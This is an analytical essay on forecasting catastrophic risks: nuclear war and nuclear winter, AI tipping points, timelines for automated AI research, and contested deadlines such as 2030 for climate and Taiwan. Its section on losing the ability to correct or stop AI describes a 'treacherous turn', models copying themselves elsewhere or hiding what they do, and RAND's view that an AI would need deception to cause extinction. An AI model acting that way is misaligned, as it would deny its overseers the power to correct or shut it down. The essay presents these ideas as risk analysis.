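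The largest war in the data killed about 17 million people in battle, so this calculation extends the curve to nearly 500 times the largest observed death toll. Vasco Grilo, who objected to the 2022 tournament's nuclear estimates, fitted about a hundred other curves to death tolls from the worst years of war since 1816. All of them matched the data almost perfectly, but the annual chance of extinction they implied ranged from zero to 15.7%, which shows how little the data constrain the estimate. Grilo's preferred figure was about 1 in 16 trillion a year, while Clare's comes to about 1 in 8,000.

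Grilo's figure does not account for weapons that could kill on a scale no past war approached, and Clare has accepted that the power law probably overstates the risk by quite a bit. Clauset told Grilo that nobody should believe any of these estimates for the extreme end of the curve. That seems right. The historical record can inform estimates for wars as large as the Second World War, but whether a war could cause extinction has to be judged from what the weapons would do.

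### The 2045 survey

The other main source of estimates is judgement. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a hundred years after Hiroshima. This threshold is much lower than the tournament's, which was the death of a tenth of humanity. The first round ran from March to May 2024, with 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters. Participants spent a median of nine hours in total on this round and a second one about policy.

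The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. A sample of 401 members of the American public, who answered a shorter questionnaire, gave 10%. Spread evenly over 21 years, the experts' figure is about 0.24% a year and the superforecasters' about 0.05%. The experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 18.5% or more.

Worried participants pointed to conflicts involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the weakening of arms control. The less worried replied that deterrence had worked since 1945, that most leaders want to survive, and that killing 10 million people would take a large nuclear exchange aimed at cities. They also thought better safety mechanisms had made accidents less likely.

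Williams and colleagues then asked how various events before 2030 would change the forecast for 2045. The table gives the median probability of each event and the median factor by which it would multiply the risk.

| Event before 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
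| Nuclear launch in mistaken belief of being under attack | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| Accidental nuclear explosion | 1% | 1 | 0.05% | 1 |
| Over 500 deaths in fighting between Russia and the US | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Over 500 deaths in fighting between China and the US | 10% | 1.8 | 6% | 2 |
| Terrorists or another non-state group acquire a nuclear weapon | 1% | 2 | 0.3% | 1.8 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |

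Both groups also thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk. These increases reflect what the events would reveal as well as what they would cause. For example, a participant might raise a forecast after fighting between Russia and the United States partly because the fighting would show that relations had been worse than forecasters had thought.

The first row bears on whether first use is a tipping point. Multiplying the experts' 5% by four gives the chance a typical expert would put on a nuclear war killing 10 million people by 2045, even after a deliberate nuclear attack, as 20%. The same calculation gives about 7% for the superforecasters. Like most of the workshop participants, both groups thought first use would greatly increase the danger but that the world would probably pull back.

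Opinion was most divided on accidents. About half the experts would raise their forecast after an accidental explosion, but about 15% of participants would lower it, because the shock might push governments to act. Forecasters in an earlier project, *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely way for that war to turn nuclear in 2022. They gave a 0.35% chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin that year.

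The most popular proposals for lowering the risk were a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and reviews by each state of how its weapons might go off by mistake. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk by 25% and the reviews would cut it by 20%, but gave each only a 15% chance of adoption. All six general policies together would halve the risk. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, a summary of a later article on the survey, participants attached less importance to a promise never to use nuclear weapons first and to ending the American president's sole authority to launch them, although these two ideas get more public attention.

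Experts have given high estimates of nuclear risk before. In a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar, 79 specialists gave a median estimate of a 20% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. No attack occurred, which was also the more likely outcome according to their forecast.

### What had changed by late 2026

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Putin offered to keep observing the main limits while the two countries worked out a replacement, but President Trump declined. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), a Russian newspaper article from August, reports that the United States wanted a better agreement that would include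 China. By December no negotiations had begun.

Without the treaty, Russia and the United States have no legal duty to refrain from loading stored warheads onto their existing missiles and bombers, though its end did not itself add warheads to any arsenal. At the start of 2025 the world had about 12,200 warheads, nearly nine-tenths of them Russian or American, compared with some 70,000 in the mid-1980s. China's stockpile, around 600 in early 2025, has been growing quickly. The Arms Control Association wants all five long-established nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

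On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Their countries, with Britain and France, had made the same declaration in 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

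Neither event is a strong reason to move far from the survey's estimates. Participants knew in 2024 that the treaty was due to expire, so their forecasts presumably allowed for it. Summits between rivals left the median participant's forecast unchanged.

The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, is harder to assess. By November it had become what Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, calls a frozen war, with rival blockades around the Strait of Hormuz. It is not a war between great powers, but the survey's participants had named the rivalry between Israel and Iran as one of five that might lead to a nuclear catastrophe. Bombing can destroy the equipment a country needs to make a nuclear weapon, but it can also give the country's leaders a stronger reason to want one. If the second effect is larger, the experts' answers imply a risk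 about 50% higher.

### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

A full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia could kill hundreds of millions of people through blast, fire and radiation. To threaten all of humanity, it would also have to harm people in countries that no missile hit. The main way it could do so is nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight, cools the world and ruins harvests.

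If a fire is intense enough, its soot rises above the clouds into the stratosphere, where rain can't wash it out. Sunlight warms the dark particles and lifts them higher, so they can stay up for years and spread around the world.

The best-known recent estimate of the famine comes from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues. They modelled a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and found that more than five billion people could die, mostly of hunger. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion. In both cases, the researchers assumed that countries would stop trading food.

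Scientists mainly dispute how much soot would get that high. The amount is a product of four things:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that turns to soot × share of soot that rises high enough

If two teams agree on the area but differ by a factor of three on each of the other three terms, their totals can differ by a factor of 27. That is enough to reduce an estimate of 150 million tonnes of soot to less than 6 million. The smaller amount would do far less harm but would still be a disaster. In the mildest case that Xia and colleagues modelled, with 5 million tonnes, about 250 million people would go without food.

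In 2018, a Los Alamos National Laboratory team led by Jon Reisner simulated the fires from an exchange of 100 Hiroshima-sized weapons between India and Pakistan. They found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it. Robock and others objected that the simulated district was a thinly built suburb with too little to burn. The simulated war was also relatively small, so the result would not carry over directly to a war with thousands of much larger weapons.

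The US National Academies reviewed the evidence on the effects of nuclear war in 2025 and found large gaps at every stage, from what would burn to how societies would respond to the loss of food. A United Nations panel is due to report on those effects in 2027. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated that a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia would have about an 11% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, assuming the main climate studies are right. Clare lowered this to around 5% because those studies are disputed.

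Even in the worst of these estimates, some three billion people survive. Australia and New Zealand grow far more food than they eat, lie a long way from the likely targets, and would cool less than the northern continents. Clare finds it hard to see how a war would reach every farmer in such places, and the Samotsvety forecasters put the chance of extinction through war this century at 0.1% for much the same reason. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also thought a nuclear catastrophe was more than fifty times as likely as extinction from nuclear war.

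A nuclear war could still be existential if the survivors never rebuilt. They would have libraries, metals already mined and refined, and people who remembered how things worked, but they might face years of hunger, broken trade and further fighting. No society has been through anything similar, so estimates of whether the survivors would recover rest on judgement, even for analysts who accept the same soot model.

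## What counts as a tipping point for AI?

Forecasters who speak of an AI tipping point may mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up because AI does the research that improves AI. They may mean the loss of people's ability to correct AI systems or switch them off. Or they may mean a slow transfer of power from people to machines, which might have no decisive moment. Any of these could happen without the others, so forecasters need a separate date for each. They also have to judge what future systems will be able to do, because AI changes every few months, whereas forecasters of nuclear war mostly argue about whether leaders will use weapons that have existed since 1945.

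### An intelligence explosion

AI companies make progress partly by using more computing power and partly by improving their software, for example with training methods that get more capability out of the same chips. People used to do nearly all the software research. If AI systems take it over, each improvement also makes them better at research, so they should find the next one sooner.

This feedback does not guarantee acceleration, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose the efficiency of AI software doubles in 12 months, which doubles the amount of research that AI can do in a month, and each doubling takes k times as much research as the one before. The next doubling then takes 12 × k/2 months. If k is 1.8, successive doublings take 12, 10.8 and 9.7 months, and progress accelerates. If k is 2.2, they take 12, 13.2 and 14.5 months, and progress slows. The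 threshold is k = 2, below which each doubling of total research effort more than doubles efficiency.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, which makes the condition harder to meet. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour doubles and compute stays the same, research goes only 1.46 (2^0.55) times as fast, which lowers the threshold for k from 2 to 1.46. With k at 1.8, the doublings now take 12, 14.8 and 18.1 months, so the feedback that would have caused an explosion fades.

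Some steps also take time no matter how many researchers there are. A company gains nothing from a better training method until it has trained a model with it, and if that takes three months, the doublings cannot become much shorter than three months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added this delay to its model of AI development in August 2026, which made very fast explosions less likely in its results.

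The danger of an intelligence explosion is that companies would make years of progress in months and end up with systems far more capable than their staff before anybody knew how to make such systems safe. One company or state might also gain a large enough lead to impose its will on everyone else. But crossing the threshold would not commit humanity to either outcome, since for some time people could still stop the process by shutting down data centres.

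David Thorstad, who criticised Ord's climate estimate, doubts that progress could accelerate for long. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) he argues that good ideas become harder to find. For example, keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He adds that research can go no faster than its slowest essential step, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess.

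The chip example is weaker than it looks. Chip density doubled about twenty times over that period, so an 18-fold increase in researchers means that each doubling took only about 16% more research than the last. That makes k about 1.16, well below the stricter threshold of 1.46. Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer. If doubling software's efficiency much less than doubles the useful research it does, the feedback could fade even with a low k. Nobody has measured well how efficiency affects research output for AI.

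### Losing the ability to correct or stop AI

A company can normally retrain or shut down a model that misbehaves. It could lose that power if the model copied itself to computers elsewhere, if the model hid what it was doing, or if so many services relied on it that nobody dared to switch it off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems to share its developers' aims during training and reveals different ones once it is deployed and capable enough. A disaster might then become unavoidable while everything still looked normal.

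Once people had lost control of an AI system, it might kill them to stop them from interfering, or as a side effect of taking land and energy for its own purposes. It might also leave them alive but permanently unable to influence their future, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND examined the first of these outcomes. They considered whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate, such as releasing extremely strong greenhouse gases. They could not describe a scenario in which AI would definitely succeed, but they could not rule one out. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war or an epidemic, so an AI system would have to find them or keep making conditions worse. The researchers concluded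 that it would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, keep running without human help, and deceive people well enough to avoid being stopped. Meeting all these conditions would take time, which would give people a chance to notice.

Machines still depend on people to run power stations and chip factories, so a superintelligent system that killed everyone within days of its creation would cut off its own electricity. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which that happens. But the same study lists deception among the requirements, and a system that was good at it might keep people from noticing the threat. The study also contains little about a world in which people survive but no longer hold power.

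The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish intelligence from the power to change the world, and argue that a clever system can do little harm unless people give it access to bank accounts, laboratories or weapons. Companies can limit that access, audit what systems do and build in fail-safes, as they do with other dangerous technology, but it is less certain that they will. Grey and Segerie point out that competition pushes companies to deploy systems before testing them properly, and an AI assistant that can spend money or run a laboratory is more useful than one that can't.

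Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. These judgements are compatible, since METR was assessing existing models and Christiano was talking about their successors. Together they show how much of the worry depends on another year of rapid progress.

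### A slow transfer of power

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most of the work, a government can live on taxes from AI companies and has less reason to care what its citizens want. The companies can use their growing wealth to lobby against limits on AI. A firm or country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that does not. Each decision to hand a task to AI can be sensible by itself, but together these decisions could leave people dependent on institutions that no longer need them.

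The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a different slow route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). The paper distinguishes "accumulative" risks from "decisive" ones, in which a single event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes the catastrophe. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. The collapse might be sudden and easy to date, but its causes would be spread over many years.

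Gradual disempowerment is much harder to date. The tipping point would come when people could no longer take power back even if most of them agreed to try, and they might find this out only by trying. Societies have often recovered lost freedoms, which is one reason to doubt that such a change would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people won back those freedoms by striking, withholding taxes or refusing to fight, and that these methods work only while rulers need people's labor, taxes and military service.

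Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work and are slow to trust new tools where mistakes are dangerous. They expect many people to move into jobs supervising AI. Slow adoption would weaken the case that an intelligence explosion will quickly transform the world, but it is a less convincing answer to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument never relied on speed. Answering them would take evidence that human supervisors still make the important decisions and do not simply approve whatever the system recommends.

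### Forecasting automated coding

Only an intelligence explosion has a driver that forecasters can track month by month, so most dated AI forecasts concern steps towards it. One such step is the "automated coder", which a leading AI company will have when it would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple model for predicting when that will happen.

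The model starts with the speed-up that AI gives to coding. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the model tracks the speed-up minus 1 and assumes that this quantity grows exponentially. If it doubles every d months, then:

months until automated coding = d × log₂((target − 1) / (present speed-up − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The speed-up minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The second and third rows below use more cautious inputs. The speed-up of 1.2 comes from the top of the range that METR measured in an experiment with software developers, and the eight-month doubling time is illustrative.

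| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Months to a speed-up of 20 | Counted from August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 53 | January 2031 |

The target affects the result much less than the present speed-up and the doubling time do, and both of those are hard to measure. The AI Futures Project's full model sets the target at 32, and using that figure in the first row adds only three or four months.

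METR's experiment found a speed-up by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR (2026) regards those figures as unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which removed some of those who benefited most. Others ran several AI agents at once, so their time on each task was hard to record. Staff surveys probably overstate the speed-up. Anthropic employees reported an average factor of 4 in April 2026, but people may overrate a tool they enjoy using.

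The speed-up reported in Anthropic's surveys also grew rapidly, from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the speed-up minus 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to about three and a half months because Anthropic's newest model had been unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

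In another survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The gain (the amount above 1) doubled about every seven months over the first year, but their forecast implies it would double about every 20 months over the second. The value of work is not the same as coding speed, so these figures cannot simply replace the model's own. But if growth in coding speed slowed as much, automated coding would be about seven years away.

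Kokotajlo and the others also forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible, so their dates leave out the chance that governments or companies will deliberately slow down. That is a real possibility. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow its work. If companies agreed to do so and automated coding came in 2035, that would not prove the model wrong.

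### How the forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland are best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagined AI automating coding and then its own research, and reaching superintelligence by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates, by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, were later. The most likely year often comes before the median because a forecast can have an early peak and a long tail of later dates.

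During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts to later dates. Around the end of that year, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026, they moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they expected (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace in the 2025 scenario, and later raised this to about 75%.

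The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues inferred that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November.

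Within a year, Lifland went from expecting automated coding in early 2032 to expecting a more advanced milestone in 2027. A revision this big is a reason for caution about the new dates as well as the old ones. The August update had expressed more confidence because three forecasting methods gave similar dates, though it acknowledged that its forecasters might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

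Forecast dates also depend on the choice of model. An earlier version of the AI Futures model relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one of that version's 33 parameters could move the forecast date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially.

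Larger groups of forecasters have given much later dates, though for different milestones. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, carried out between 20 April and 11 May. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
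- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The panel forecast the arrival of AGI indirectly. Participants estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the year this would happen if it did. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80%. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. A typical expert would therefore give about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%.

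The definition explains some of the gap with Lifland and colleagues. A system could be superhuman at AI research and still be worse at law or architecture than a good professional, and the panel would then have to recognise what the system could do. An intelligence explosion could therefore be well under way before AGI arrived by this definition.

AI progress almost overtook one of the panel's short-term forecasts while the survey was still open. Participants predicted the longest software task that any AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's forecast and came within 20 minutes of the experts', with more than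 seven months of the year left. Participants in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated AI progress, so there is some reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel did, though one coding test is weak evidence about AI's ability to do every office job.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Outcome | Date or probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, median later |
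| About the end of 2025 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Automated coding | Medians of late 2029 and early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Automated coding | Medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| April–May 2026 | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
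| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment that changed so many forecasts. Its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that in the year to October 2026 the company's models improved about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

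The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing so much of the acceleration to AI, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust.

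Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI would have to speed up individual researchers to double the rate of capability progress. Capability depends on software and training compute, so if compute grows at its usual rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast. Software research needs labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settled on a speedup of about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported a speedup of 12 times. If the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

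Karthik Tadepalli at first largely accepted METR's findings, but now thinks that people have changed their forecasts too quickly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) observes that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but did not rule out the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers became much more productive would be foolish not to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli later calculated that such an increase would bring AI's share of the acceleration below half.

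Tadepalli also doubts the staff polls. By Greenblatt's formula, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, a company would rather give up 91% of its research compute than its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute. Losing that much would slow progress to 85% of its former pace (0.7^0.45), which a labour speed-up of only about 1.3 times would offset.

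The 1.3 figure probably underestimates AI's total contribution, because OpenAI's researchers were comparing the newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with having no AI. They also work at a different company. But these differences can't explain the whole gap between 1.3 and 12, and it is harder to answer carelessly when asked what you would give up than when clicking on emojis in a staff poll. If extra chips for experiments produced part of the acceleration, it can continue only as long as Anthropic can keep adding chips faster than it used to.

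OpenAI's data raise a similar problem. A language model learns to predict text during pretraining, before it is trained as a helpful assistant. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's results, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models, tested on the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

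AI might have found better pretraining methods, but a backlog of human research is a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's rapid improvement. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A new model in about March 2026 then combined two years of human research at once, and later models could quickly use computing power that the company had been unable to use before. If that is right, the rapid improvement should fade once OpenAI has caught up. Continued improvement at the same rate through 2027 would be better evidence of feedback.

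Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Progress in reinforcement learning has caused a jump in capabilities before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A new method can therefore speed up progress without starting a self-sustaining process.

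In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to the news site Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually strong results to more compute and investment. But on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its most senior executives, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

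Kavukcuoglu may have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, which could be true even if the overall pace has not changed. The October report deserves more weight because it is based on measurements, while the November statement was a remark in an interview. Tadepalli sees DeepMind's recent success as a further reason for doubt. If AI's help with research were decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have widened their lead, but DeepMind has nearly caught up with them in public releases.

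Two well-informed observers drew different conclusions from AI's progress in 2026. On 13 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produced AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

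Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a proof in minutes and a system can practise on millions of problems. AI research is less well suited, since many experiments need expensive compute, though their results are usually clear. In work such as running a company or negotiating a treaty, it may take years to learn whether a decision was right. Tadepalli notes that people who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research but think that a lack of data from other kinds of work will hold AI back. METR's assessment of Anthropic cannot settle that dispute, because it mostly measured tasks with clear answers.

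## Why is a date such as 2030 hard to justify?

Dates close to 2030 come up in all three debates. Climate campaigners warned in 2018 that the world had twelve years to prevent a catastrophe. American officials have warned that China might attack Taiwan by 2027. Some analysts think AGI will either arrive by about 2030 or take much longer. These claims have real sources, but those sources established less than the dates suggest.

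### Twelve years to save the climate

In October 2018 the IPCC published a special report on 1.5°C of global warming, the more ambitious of the two limits in the Paris climate agreement. It concluded that the world was likely to reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if warming continued at the current rate. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces the "12 years" slogan to the early end of that range, 2030, which newspapers turned into a deadline for avoiding disaster.

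The year 2030 also appeared elsewhere in the IPCC's report, as a milestone on emissions paths that would hold warming to about 1.5°C. On these paths, as the consultancy Carbone 4 summarises them, carbon dioxide emissions fell by 45% by 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. A world that cut emissions by 40% would end up a little warmer than one that cut them by 45%, but the IPCC did not describe 2030 as a threshold for abrupt change.

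Myles Allen, a coordinating lead author for the report's opening chapter, objected to the slogan in an article that Tax Research UK (2019) reproduced. He complained that it could mean either that climate chaos would arrive after 12 years or that people had 12 years to avert it, and that both readings were misleading.

Asayama and colleagues add that a climate deadline moves as emissions change. Countdown clocks divide the carbon dioxide that people can still emit without exceeding a temperature limit by annual emissions. If 400 billion tonnes remain and the world emits 40 billion a year, the clock shows ten years, or twenty if emissions halve. Net zero would stop the clock, and removing carbon dioxide from the air would turn it back.

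Politicians facing a deadline can also extend it without cutting emissions. They can let the temperature overshoot 1.5°C and count the target as met if it falls back to that level later. Or they could reflect sunlight away from the Earth, which would stop the warming for a while but leave the carbon dioxide in the air. Asayama and colleagues also worry that talk of an emergency could help to justify authoritarian government, and that people who are not already concerned will find it alarmist.

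The world now seems likely to reach 1.5°C at about the early end of the 2018 range. According to RealClimate, the IPCC's next assessment moved its estimate to the early 2030s, and Changemakr Asia reports a new United Nations estimate of 2030. That makes the crossing easier to date, but 1.5°C is still not a tipping point for the whole climate. Coral reefs come closest. The National Oceanography Centre's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* puts their threshold at 1 to 1.5°C, and the world has already warmed past most of that range.

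### China's 2027 goal

In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned Congress that a Chinese threat to Taiwan would be manifest "in the next six years" (Improve the News, *Will China invade Taiwan*). The period to 2027 became known as the Davidson window. In 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had told China's army to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully. Burns immediately added that this did not mean China would attack in 2027 (Hõbepappel, 2026).

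The claim therefore rests on a goal for military readiness, which China has never publicly confirmed. China's army could miss that goal, or meet it without the country's leaders ever starting a war. In March 2026 the American intelligence agencies concluded that China did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timeline for unification, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026).

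By October, American officials thought China was increasingly unlikely to invade Taiwan before 2028. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports two main reasons. An anti-corruption campaign had slowed military preparations and left just two active officials, one of them Xi, on the seven-member commission that runs the armed forces. China's leaders also wanted to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election would bring in a friendlier government. If it did not, the American officials expected the danger to grow from 2028 on. In 2021, nobody could have predicted either reason from the growth of China's navy.

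Other people have moved the predicted date later. In 2021, the warning was that China might invade Taiwan within six years. *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (Kapper, 2026) reports that some of President Trump's advisers feared in May 2026 that Xi might act within five years.

Forecasters take the possibility of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 seriously, but their estimates vary widely. The Metaculus user casens (2022) asked about several dates in *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?*, and the site has related questions about a blockade and about control of the island. On Manifold, people bet play money on *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* A comment there quotes a 2025 estimate by Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global dangers.

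| Forecast dated | Forecasters | Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Metaculus | Invasion before 2030 | 25% |
| 2025 | Sentinel | Attempted invasion by 2030 | 43% (range 20–70%) |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | Invasion by 2028 | 10% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | Blockade by 2030 | 40% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | China controls at least half of Taiwan before 2030 | 13% |
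| May 2026 | Manifold | Invasion before 2030 | 32% |

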